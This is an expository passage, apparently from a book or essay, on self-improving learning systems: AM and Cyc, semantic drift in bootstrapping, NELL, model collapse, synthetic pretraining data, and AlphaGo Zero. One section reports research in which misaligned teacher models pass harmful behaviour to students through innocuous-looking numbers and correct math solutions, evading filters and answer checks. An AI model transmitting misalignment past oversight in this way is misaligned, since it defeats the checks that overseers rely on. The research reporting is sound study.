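Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later called AM a methodological failure because nobody did follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Lenat's thesis did include some experiments, in which AM was almost as productive when he added concepts from plane geometry and tolerated many kinds of "de-tuning", but a few concepts, such as equality, had a huge effect on its behaviour. These experiments show that some of the prior knowledge mattered far more than the rest, but they don't separate the contribution of the heuristics from that of Lisp.

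### The case for knowledge first

Lenat concluded more broadly from this work that his programs had known too little. In their 1987 paper *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, he and the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum argued that a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. They called this the Knowledge Principle. They added the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that a program facing something unexpected needs to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject.

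Lenat and Feigenbaum applied the same reasoning to learning. If a system learns new things by relating them to what it already knows, one that starts with very little knowledge will learn slowly. They therefore thought that people should first enter a large body of knowledge by hand, after which the system could do more and more of the learning itself.

Lenat had already begun to build such a body of knowledge in 1984 with Cyc, a project that started at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. The plan was to spend a decade writing down real-world facts and the common sense that an encyclopedia leaves out, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Lenat hoped eventually to combine Cyc with EURISKO's methods of discovery. He knew the project was a long shot, but the profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as saying that a 2–10% chance of dramatically affecting how the world works is worth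 taking.

Cyc produced a very large collection of common-sense statements and software that reasons from them, and companies and government agencies used it. But it never came to acquire most of its knowledge by itself, and people were still adding to it by hand decades later. This counts against the prediction that enough hand-entered knowledge would let a system take over its own learning. It is weak evidence, though, because nobody knew how much knowledge would be enough, and a defender can always reply that Cyc had too little. The outcome also fits what the computer scientist Richard Sutton later called the Bitter Lesson, that general methods that take advantage of more computation tend to overtake hand-built knowledge.

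### Growing knowledge from a few seeds

Other researchers tried to get knowledge from text with very little human input. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) describes a program that identifies which meaning a word has in context, such as whether "plant" means a living thing or a factory. A person might start by marking "plant" as living when "life" is nearby and as a factory when "manufacturing" is nearby. The program learns which other words tend to appear near each meaning, uses them to label more cases, and repeats the process with the larger set.

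Two regularities of language help keep this loop from drifting. A word usually keeps one meaning throughout a text, and it usually has one meaning in a given combination with another word. If the program labels four uses of "plant" in an article as living and a fifth as a factory, the first regularity suggests that the fifth label is wrong, so the program can correct some of its own pseudo-labels. Yarowsky reported accuracy above 96%, which rivalled methods that learned from hand-labelled text. A person had to build these regularities into the program, as with the check on $a+b$ and $b+a$ in the addition experiment.

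In 2005 Eisner and Karakos reduced the human help needed to choose seeds. Their program tried many candidate seeds and kept the ones that led to the most plausible outcome. On Canadian parliamentary records, this worked significantly better than choosing seeds by hand.

Collecting an open-ended list of words is harder than choosing between two meanings. In 2007 James Curran and colleagues described a common failure of programs that collect such lists as semantic drift. The collected words quickly move away from the meaning of the seed words, as Murphy and Curran explain in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*. Suppose a program is collecting names of countries. It accepts a pattern that occurs with at least two words on its list, and a word that occurs in at least two accepted patterns.

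1. The seeds are France, Japan and Brazil. They share the patterns "the president of …" and "flew home to …", which add Chad and Jordan to the list.
2. Chad and Jordan are also men's names. Both occur in "his brother …" and "… and his wife", so the program accepts these patterns.
3. The new patterns add Kevin and Brian, which bring in more patterns for names, and soon the list contains more men than countries.

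The program followed its rule at every step, and every word on the list was a country until the third step. Checking the words after the second step would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the patterns.

Curran and colleagues' remedy, mutual exclusion bootstrapping, collects several categories at once and doesn't let them overlap. If the program is also collecting men's names, the pattern "his brother …" will turn up for both categories, so the program can discard it. But a strict rule would also discard Jordan, which belongs to both categories. The method also protects only against drift into categories that someone thought to include.

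In *Reducing Semantic Drift with Bagging and Distributional Similarity*, McIntosh and Curran (2009) found that results varied greatly with the seeds, and that good seeds for one algorithm could be very poor for another. They combined runs from many automatically extracted sets of seeds, but drift still appeared in later rounds. Adding a filter that compared the contexts in which words appear raised precision (the share of collected items that are correct) by more than 10% on large word lists.

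### NELL and a loop that ran for years

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) applied these ideas on a much larger scale. Tom Mitchell, who had argued in 1980 that learners need bias, led the project at Carnegie Mellon University. From January 2010, the program ran continuously, extracting facts from the web and retraining itself on them.

Mitchell (2014) lists the program's inputs as the web, an ontology, about a dozen examples of each item in the ontology, and occasional interaction with human trainers. The ontology listed categories, such as cities and athletes, and relations between them, such as which athlete plays which sport. It also recorded which categories exclude each other, so evidence that something was a city counted against its being an athlete.

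NELL had other defences against drift. Separate learners used the words around a phrase, the structure of web pages and the form of the phrase, and another component combined their evidence. According to Mitchell (2010), NELL added at most 250 noun phrases to a category in each round. It added a relation only if its confidence was high and both items were of the right type. This let it use some unlikely patterns, such as "X is the Tiger Woods of Y", with less risk of collecting nonsense.

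Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, reported that after 67 days NELL had accepted more than 242,000 beliefs, with an estimated precision of 74%. Precision fell from about 90% for beliefs added in the first third of the rounds to 71% in the second and 57% in the last.

Drift may not explain all of this decline. A learner tends to find the easiest facts first, and a small category such as countries soon runs out of true members, so later additions are more likely to be wrong even if the learner hasn't become worse. But NELL also retrained on its mistakes, so the constraints probably slowed drift without stopping it.

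By 2014 NELL held more than 70 million candidate beliefs. These included statements that the system had not accepted, so the figure isn't comparable with the 242,000 from 2010. People also occasionally corrected the system, so its later record doesn't show how well it would have done alone.

### How far the history supports the claim

All of these programs started with substantial prior knowledge, so their successes can't show that such knowledge was necessary. Their failures are more informative, but they have more than one explanation. AM may have stalled because it knew too little about number theory, or because its methods of editing concepts no longer suited the way it wrote them. The first explanation led Lenat to Cyc. If the second is right, AM needed better representations, which a system might be able to learn. Lenat's experience with EURISKO fits the second explanation at least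 as well, since heuristics began to produce good heuristics after he changed how he wrote them.

The case for outside checks is stronger. EURISKO's team could stop heuristics like H59 only by preventing heuristics from modifying part of the code, and NELL's precision fell even though its ontology ruled out many errors. An ontology can rule out an athlete in a list of cities, but not a plausible name that belongs to no real city. These programs were tiny by current standards and had no pretrained weights, so they show little about how much of their hand-built knowledge pretraining could have replaced.

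## What happens to a generative model retrained on its own output?

Pretrained weights might replace much of the knowledge that people wrote into these early programs by hand. But a model that keeps retraining on its own output can lose part of what it learned in pretraining. This is called model collapse, and it can involve both the loss of rare cases and growing distortion. In its simplest form, it can result from finite sampling alone.

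### How sampling loses rare cases

Suppose a model writes 100 texts, its successor learns exactly the frequencies in that sample, and the process repeats. If one kind of story makes up 1% of the first model's output, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no such story. If so, the successor gives that kind of story zero probability, and no later generation can produce one.

One measure of variety is the chance that two randomly chosen texts are of different kinds. If kind $i$ has probability $q_i$, this is $V(q)=1-\sum_i q_i^2$. To see how it changes, pick a text from the sample, put it back and pick again. With probability $1/N$ you get the same text twice, so the kinds must match. Otherwise you have two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability $V(q)$. This gives the formula that Zenil and colleagues use:

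$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(q_{t+1})\mid q_t\right]=\left(1-\frac1N\right)V(q_t).$$

Larger samples slow the loss of variety but don't stop it. With $N=100$, each generation loses 1% of the remaining variety on average, so half is gone after about 69 generations. With $N=10{,}000$, losing half takes about 6,900 generations.

The average share of each kind doesn't change, though. Under repeated resampling, the addition model that is right four times in five eventually gives only one answer, with an 80% chance that it is 132 and a 20% chance that it is 122. So sampling alone removes variety without making the answers worse on average. It does the most damage where rare cases matter, as with uncommon diseases or minority dialects.

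### How fitting adds error

Real models don't copy frequencies exactly. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) identifies two sources of error besides the finite sample. Training may fail to find the best fit, or the model may be too simple to represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the weights of mice and elephants gives a high probability to animals with weights in between. The next model then trains on these imaginary animals as if they were real, and adds its own errors.

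One theorem covers a generative model that is a bell curve. Each generation draws $n$ values from the current curve and uses their mean and variance for the next one. The variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, yet the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

These results are compatible because one describes the average over many runs and the other describes a typical run. If the original variance is $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the mean after $t$ rounds is $t\sigma^2/n$, which grows forever. In a typical run with $n=100$, however, the variance halves roughly every 70 rounds, and the mean of a very narrow curve hardly moves. The expected error keeps growing only because of rare runs in which the curve becomes extremely wide. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what happens with near certainty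 in a single run. This definition seems more useful for large language models, since nobody can afford to train a series of them many times and average the results.

### The experiments that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The model then read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and generated the dataset for the model after it, and the process repeated.

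Later models trained without any of the original articles did worse on real Wikipedia text, though they still learned part of the task. The decline was only minor when every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data. These models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

The later models wrote more text that the first model could easily predict. They also produced a growing number of sequences that the first model would almost never have written. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

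This experiment shows that training on generated text can damage a model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of finite sampling. The models produced text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations. Each generation therefore discarded unlikely text by design, as well as any it lost by chance.

Around the same time, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied image generators in three kinds of loop:

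- In the fully synthetic loop, models trained only on generated images.
- In the augmentation loop, a fixed set of real images stayed in the training data.
- In the fresh-data loop, new real images arrived at every generation.

"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" concluded that without enough fresh real data in each generation, either quality or variety would progressively decline. It called this Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. Favouring high-quality generated images can protect quality at the expense of variety.

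### Keeping the old data

Collapse is most dramatic when each generation's output replaces the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data with letting it accumulate. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset the size of TinyStories, and a new model was trained from scratch on either that dataset alone or all the data so far.

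When each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the loss on the original TinyStories data rose with each generation, for every model size tested. When the synthetic data were added to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. Adding data also makes the training set larger, so a control experiment used purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, but more slowly. The original "real" data were themselves machine-made, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, but they helped because they came from outside the loop and stayed in the training set.

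The same contrast appeared in a generator of molecular shapes. In a generator of face images, however, error still rose when data accumulated, although much more slowly than when data were replaced. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which a simpler example can explain. Suppose $T$ noisy measurements of a length have an average that misses the true value $\theta$ by $e_1$, so the first estimate is $\hat\theta_1=\theta+e_1$. The "model" now generates $T$ new measurements around its own estimate, with fresh noise that moves their average by $e_2$. If these replace the old data, the next estimate is $\theta+e_1+e_2$. If the old data stay, the new measurements are only half of the total, and the next estimate is $\theta+e_1+e_2/2$. In the third round the new data are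 a third of the total, so the new noise counts for $e_3/3$, and in general

$$\hat\theta_n=\theta+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i}{i}.$$

The errors are independent and each has the same variance $v$, so the expected squared error is $v\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2}\right)$. This sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6\approx1.64$, a limit that Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century. Under replacement, every error counts in full and the total is $nv$. The expected squared error, as a multiple of the first model's, is then:

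| Training data in round $n$ | Formula | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed size | $n$ | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, growing size | $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$ | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Everything so far | $1+\frac14+\dots+\frac1{n^2}$ | 1.55 | 1.63 |

By round 100 the real measurements are only 1% of the accumulated data, but they still keep the error bounded. Even so, every later model in this example is worse on average than the first one, which trained only on real data.

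Linear regression is also an unusually well-behaved case. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the analysis to maximum-likelihood fitting, a much broader class of methods. Under standard assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided the samples are large enough. The required sample size grows only slowly with the number of rounds. Without those assumptions, the paper constructs cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly despite accumulation, even though the same method would recover the true distribution from enough real data. These cases are artificial, but they show that accumulation is not guaranteed to prevent collapse in general.

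A fixed set of real data can also help counteract the errors as well as dilute them. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) trains an image generator on its own output to find out how this distorts the model, then steers it in the opposite direction. The paper reports that this completely prevented the decline in the augmentation loop, using no outside information beyond the original images.

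### How fast the outside share can shrink

A training loop can instead include some outside data in every round. In Zenil's idealised mixture, a constant share of outside data steadily removes the initial error. Zenil and colleagues now show that the share can fall towards zero and still remove all of that error, as long as it doesn't fall too fast.

Let $\alpha_s$ be the outside share in round $s$, counting from zero. After $t$ rounds, the fraction of the initial error that remains is

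$$\beta_t=(1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1}).$$

If the share is $1/(t+2)$, it takes the values $\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac14$ and so on. The fraction of the initial error rate that remains after $t$ rounds is then $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34\cdots\tfrac{t}{t+1}$, which cancels to $1/(t+1)$. An addition model that starts wrong 20% of the time is wrong 2% of the time after nine rounds and 0.2% after 99.

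If the share is $1/(t+2)^2$, it runs through $\tfrac14,\tfrac19,\tfrac1{16}$ and so on. Each factor has the form

$$1-\frac1{k^2}=\frac{(k-1)(k+1)}{k^2},$$

and the product cancels to $\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$, which approaches one half. The same addition model will therefore always be wrong more than 10% of the time, however long the loop runs.

If no round uses only outside data, the initial error disappears exactly when the shares of outside data add up to infinity. Shares of $\tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14, \dots$ do, but shares of $\tfrac14, \tfrac19, \tfrac1{16}, \dots$ add up to only $\pi^2/6-1\approx0.64$. The second series helps in an accumulating dataset because it limits the total noise, but here it limits the total correction, so some of the initial error remains.

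These calculations ignore sampling noise. With finite samples, it is enough if the number of outside examples per round also grows without limit. For example, if outside data make up a share of $1/(t+2)$ in a training set of $(t+2)^2$ examples, there are 100 outside examples among 10,000 in round 98 and 1,000 among a million in round 998, so their number grows while their share shrinks toward zero. The result also assumes that the outside data come from the right distribution and that the model can represent the mixture exactly, which is optimistic for a real network.

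### Strong collapse and the dispute over definitions

A bounded error may still be too high. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that, in a regression setting, a model may not keep improving as its training set grows if a fixed share of the set is synthetic, even a share as small as 1%. They also found that larger models can make the problem worse, although beyond a certain size they may reduce it.

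The measurement example shows why. Suppose 1% of the measurements come from a source that is always one unit too high, and the learner can't tell which ones they are. If each measurement has a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ measurements is about

$$\frac1n+(0.01)^2.$$

The first term falls as the dataset grows, but the second stays at 0.0001. The two are equal at 10,000 measurements, and after that more data of the same kind help very little. If the synthetic source were only a tenth of a unit too high, the second term would be a hundred times smaller. So a small synthetic share can stop further improvement, but whether the effect is noticeable depends on how wrong the synthetic data are.

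This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because they ask whether the error stays finite as the loop repeats, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers in this field often address different questions like these without recognising it. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including any increase in error, an error that grows without limit, the loss of rare cases and the appearance of data unlike anything real.

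In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse because the model had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity in the 2023 version of Shumailov's Wikipedia experiment also rose and then settled, at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which is a real loss but hardly makes the model useless.

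Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming results depend on unrealistic set-ups, since developers don't delete all their old data each time they train a new model. Meta, for instance, trained the first three versions of Llama on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are partly defending their own results, but I think the group is right that wholesale collapse is avoidable in pretraining.

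They still regard the loss of rare cases as a serious threat. Average error is a poor way to detect this loss, because a model can improve on common text while it gets worse on unusual text.

### Which parts of language change

Repeated self-training can also change the grammar of a model's output. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) tracked 17 features of English through eleven generations of five small models (124 million to 2.8 billion parameters). Each generation wrote 3,000 texts and trained on them, with no human text mixed in.

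In GPT-2, the smallest model, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" became 126% more frequent, and hedges such as "perhaps" became 44% more frequent. Question marks fell by 92%, parentheses by 57%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. The text seemed to become richer by some common measures, with longer words and less repetition within each passage. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity on its own text fell from 41 to 13, meaning that it could predict that text much more easily.

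Liu argues that structures with more nested grammatical dependencies decay faster because the model must make several correct choices in a row to produce them. He assigned each feature a depth from 0 to 3 before measuring how it changed. Across the five models, the rank correlation between depth and decay was 0.54, compared with 0.23 for how common the feature was at the start. For GPT-2 trained the same way on fresh human text, the correlation with depth was only 0.04, which suggests that ordinary further training isn't responsible for the pattern.

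The evidence that grammar changes unevenly is fairly good, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant, and three shorter runs gave correlations between 0.09 and 0.18. Individual features also changed differently in different models. In one of the larger models, question marks increased by 44% and parentheses became about eight times as common.

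Exclamation marks are another difficulty, because they have a depth of 0 but almost disappeared from GPT-2's output. Liu suggests that they were too rare at the start to benefit from the process that amplified the other shallow features. But they appeared 1.03 times per thousand tokens, only slightly less often than hedges, which appeared 1.16 times and increased. The set-up may also have contributed to some of the changes. All the prompts were openings of statements, which favours essays over dialogue, and the sampling method penalised repeated words, which may explain part of the apparent gain in vocabulary.

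### When a model can't recognise its own output

A developer could avoid many of these problems by removing a model's output from later training data. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study what a generator can still achieve when that output returns to the data unlabelled. In their game, an adversary secretly picks a language, defined as an infinite set of strings, from a known collection. The adversary reveals the language's strings one at a time, and the generator produces a string after each. The generator wins if, from some point on, every string it produces is a new member of the language.

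In the replay version, the adversary can also show the generator its own earlier output, including its mistakes. Suppose the strings are numbers, and a generator that has seen 2, 4 and 6 guesses 7. If 7 appears later, it may belong to the language, or the adversary may only be repeating the guess. A generator that ignored all its earlier output could discard real evidence too, because the adversary can hold back genuine members of the language until the generator has guessed them.

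Whether replay matters depends on what the generator has to guarantee:

- If one fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every language in the collection, replay makes no difference, and the same number still suffices. The generator restricts what it produces at first, so that it doesn't fill the stream with its own guesses.
- If the number can depend on the language, replay makes success impossible for some countably infinite collections that would otherwise be manageable.
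- If the generator only has to succeed eventually, it can still do so for every countable collection, but not for some larger ones.
- If it has to name a whole language instead of producing single strings, replay can defeat it even when the collection is finite.

These are worst-case results about an adversary that chooses what to replay, so they don't predict what will happen to a typical language model. The game also requires only that the output be valid and new, so a generator that never left one narrow part of the language would win, even though it had lost most of the variety that Shumailov and colleagues care about. The results give some theoretical support to watermarks and data cleaning, but also show that neither can work in every case.

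### Synthetic text in real pretraining

Developers who deliberately train on synthetic text rarely use loops like these. They usually have a model rewrite web pages or write textbook-style material, then filter the output and mix it with human text. These practices don't cover the machine-written text already on the web, which nobody chose for training.

Theory gives no single safe share of synthetic data. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) describes earlier work in which augmentation loops did not necessarily collapse if the synthetic share was low enough. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) finds that, for a simple image-generation model with a fixed amount of real data, adding synthetic data first makes the model worse, but adding more beyond a threshold makes it better.

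*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful direct evidence I know of. The study trained more than a thousand language models on different mixtures of web text, rewritten web text and generated textbooks. With a large data budget, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text. The best share of synthetic text varied with model size and the amount of data, but for rewritten text it tended towards about 30%.

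Models trained only on generated textbooks did less well, with notably higher loss in many areas, especially when datasets were small. Mixtures that included these textbooks showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. The 30% figure is therefore specific to one kind of synthetic text and a single round of training, and it marks the best mixture rather than the point at which harm begins.

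Rewriting text can also be better than repeating it. *Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot AI, compared ways of teaching a model facts from the same source material. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% accuracy on a test of factual questions, while one pass over each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reported that models trained up to 7.7 times faster on its rewritten data than on open web data. Both results come from companies with an interest in the method, but they are consistent with Kang and colleagues' view that well-made synthetic text can help.

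These results are consistent with the mathematics of collapse, because rewriting is not a closed loop. The facts in a rewritten page mostly come from its human author, and the model mainly changes how they are expressed. A textbook that a model writes from its own weights has much less outside content, so it is closer to the loops in which collapse occurs. This may be why the two kinds of data performed so differently, though textbooks also cover a narrower range of styles than the web does.

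### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Generated data can also change a model in ways unrelated to the data's apparent content. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't just numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

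The effect also extends to harmful behavior. In another experiment, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and it sometimes gave violent or otherwise harmful answers to innocent questions. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its number lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

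The trait transfers mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same or very similar weights. It usually didn't transfer between different model families. The student also has to train on the data. Showing it the same lists of numbers in a prompt didn't transfer the trait, which is evidence that the lists don't contain a hidden message any capable model could read.

A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Suppose the teacher differs from the common starting point by a small change in its weights, $\Delta_T$. To a first approximation, this changes its outputs by $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, its own weights change by $\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Then

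$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, and usually move towards them, whatever the inputs are. If a small training step increased the teacher's preference for owls, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers tends to increase the student's preference for owls too. The argument fails if the two models start with different weights, because their matrices then differ. The proof covers only a single small step, so it doesn't guarantee that a trait will transfer over a full training run.

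Cloud and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They gave a teacher network extra outputs unrelated to digits, and trained a student to match only those outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised more than half of the real digits correctly, although it had never trained on a digit or the teacher's digit labels. This worked only when the two networks had the same initial weights.

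The effect can also be fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced much of it to a small number of positions where teachers with different biases would have generated different tokens. Excluding those positions from the training loss largely stopped the transfer. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it too.

A system that trains on its own output, or on that of a recent version of itself, will normally meet the condition of shared weights, so an external check on correctness may not stop unwanted traits from being reinforced. Cloud and colleagues tested this by training students on a misaligned teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They kept only solutions with the right final answer and removed any that looked misaligned, but the students still became misaligned. Checking the answers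 does not detect a trait passed on through correct solutions.

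## Why does self-play succeed in Go and drift in negotiation and language?

A model that keeps retraining on its own text tends to get worse, yet the strongest Go programs learned almost entirely from games against themselves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. It started with random weights and no human games, and within days it was far stronger than any person. Its success depended on how it turned its games into training data and on the kind of game it played.

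### How search improves the network

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position $s$ and produces two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p},v)=f_\theta(s).$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ gives each move a probability, $v$ estimates the result for the current player (from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win), and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The network's first guess is quick but unreliable, so the program improves on it with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of moves on a simulated board.

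Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $N$ counts how often the search has tried a move, $P$ is the network's probability for that move, $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions it led to, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in $Q$ for every move on the path.

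Suppose $c=1$ and the search has run 15 simulations. It has tried move A 14 times, with $P=0.6$ and $Q=0.2$, so A scores about 0.35. It has tried move B once, with $P=0.3$ and $Q=0$, so B scores about 0.58. The search therefore tries B next, even though A has the higher $Q$ so far.

After 1,600 simulations, the share of visits that each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program picks its move from these, plays the game to the end and records the result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

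$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

If the network predicted 0.4 and the player won, the first term is 0.36. The second term trains the network's move probabilities to match the search's share of visits to each move. If the network gave three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search gave them 20%, 75% and 5% of its visits, this term is 1.12. It falls to 0.69 if the network learns to match the visit shares exactly. The last term discourages large weights.

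The network trains on the output of a search that makes 1,600 evaluations, rather than on its own raw output, and the rules of the game determine the result used to correct those evaluations. Zenil and colleagues' argument that imitation has no direction therefore doesn't apply here. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, so the search gave the network much better moves to learn from than its own.

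### What the programs achieved

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and generated 4.9 million games, then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm but started from human games and had handcrafted features, so the match doesn't show which of these made it weaker.

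Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it at Go within a day.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reported these results:

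| Game | Opponent | Training time | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | 12 hours | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 13 days | won 61% of games |

The short training times are a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games. But during play, AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 60 million.

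### What people supplied in advance

Both programs began with a good deal of prior knowledge, which falls under the headings of fact, bias and external check:

| Supplied knowledge | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and legal moves | yes | yes | fact |
| Final result of each game | yes | yes | external check |
| Board encoded as a grid, with a network to match | yes | yes | bias |
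| Tree search | yes | yes | bias |
| Rotations and reflections of the board | yes | no | bias |
| Human games or strategy | no | no | – |

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, an earlier account of AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) add two smaller details. They adjusted the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game and scored very long games of chess and shogi as draws.

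The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to DeepMind's description of these programs as starting *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. His *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats intelligence as the product of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing things, innate knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. Programmers built tree search into AlphaGo Zero and gave it a network whose layers recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. People also chose to use the board's symmetries for Go but not for chess. Marcus concluded that the program shows the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with".

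He compared it with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games, which started with only the screen, the score and the joystick moves. He suspected this system would fail at Go but had no test results to show it. The DeepMind paper that introduced MuZero, a later program, describes learning methods that don't use a model to plan as far behind the best programs in chess and Go, which gives his suspicion some support.

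One can reply to Marcus that none of this built-in knowledge contains human strategy. AlphaGo Zero was even free to fill in its own eyes, the empty points that keep a group of stones alive, although all previous programs had a rule against doing so. It rediscovered standard corner sequences and then preferred variations that nobody had known. It also learned very late about ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. If the design had contained human strategy, the program would probably have learned in a more human order.

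"Blank slate" is a poor description of a program that starts with a perfect simulator and a built-in search, but the program did learn its strategy from self-play.

AlphaZero's results also suggest that some of the built-in knowledge only saved time. AlphaGo Zero used rotations and reflections to turn each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero did not, and it still won their match. For chess and shogi, Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves instead of one arranged by board square. Training was slightly slower, but the final result was almost the same. The network design suits Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move, but it worked for both. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program could be both general and strong.

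### A program that learned the rules

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), removed the simulator from the search. Its network converts the board or screen into an internal state, a list of numbers, and learns to predict what follows each move. The search uses these predictions to plan. The internal state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as it leads to accurate plans.

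MuZero kept AlphaZero's search and still trained on the search's results. It was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi and set a new standard on Atari games. The real game still ran outside the network and determined which moves were legal and who had won. MuZero therefore shows that a system can learn a game's rules, but it still relied on those rules as an external check.

### Why any equilibrium will do

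Go, chess and shogi are unusually suitable for self-play because they are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A pair of strategies is in equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In these games, a player's expected score is the same in every equilibrium.

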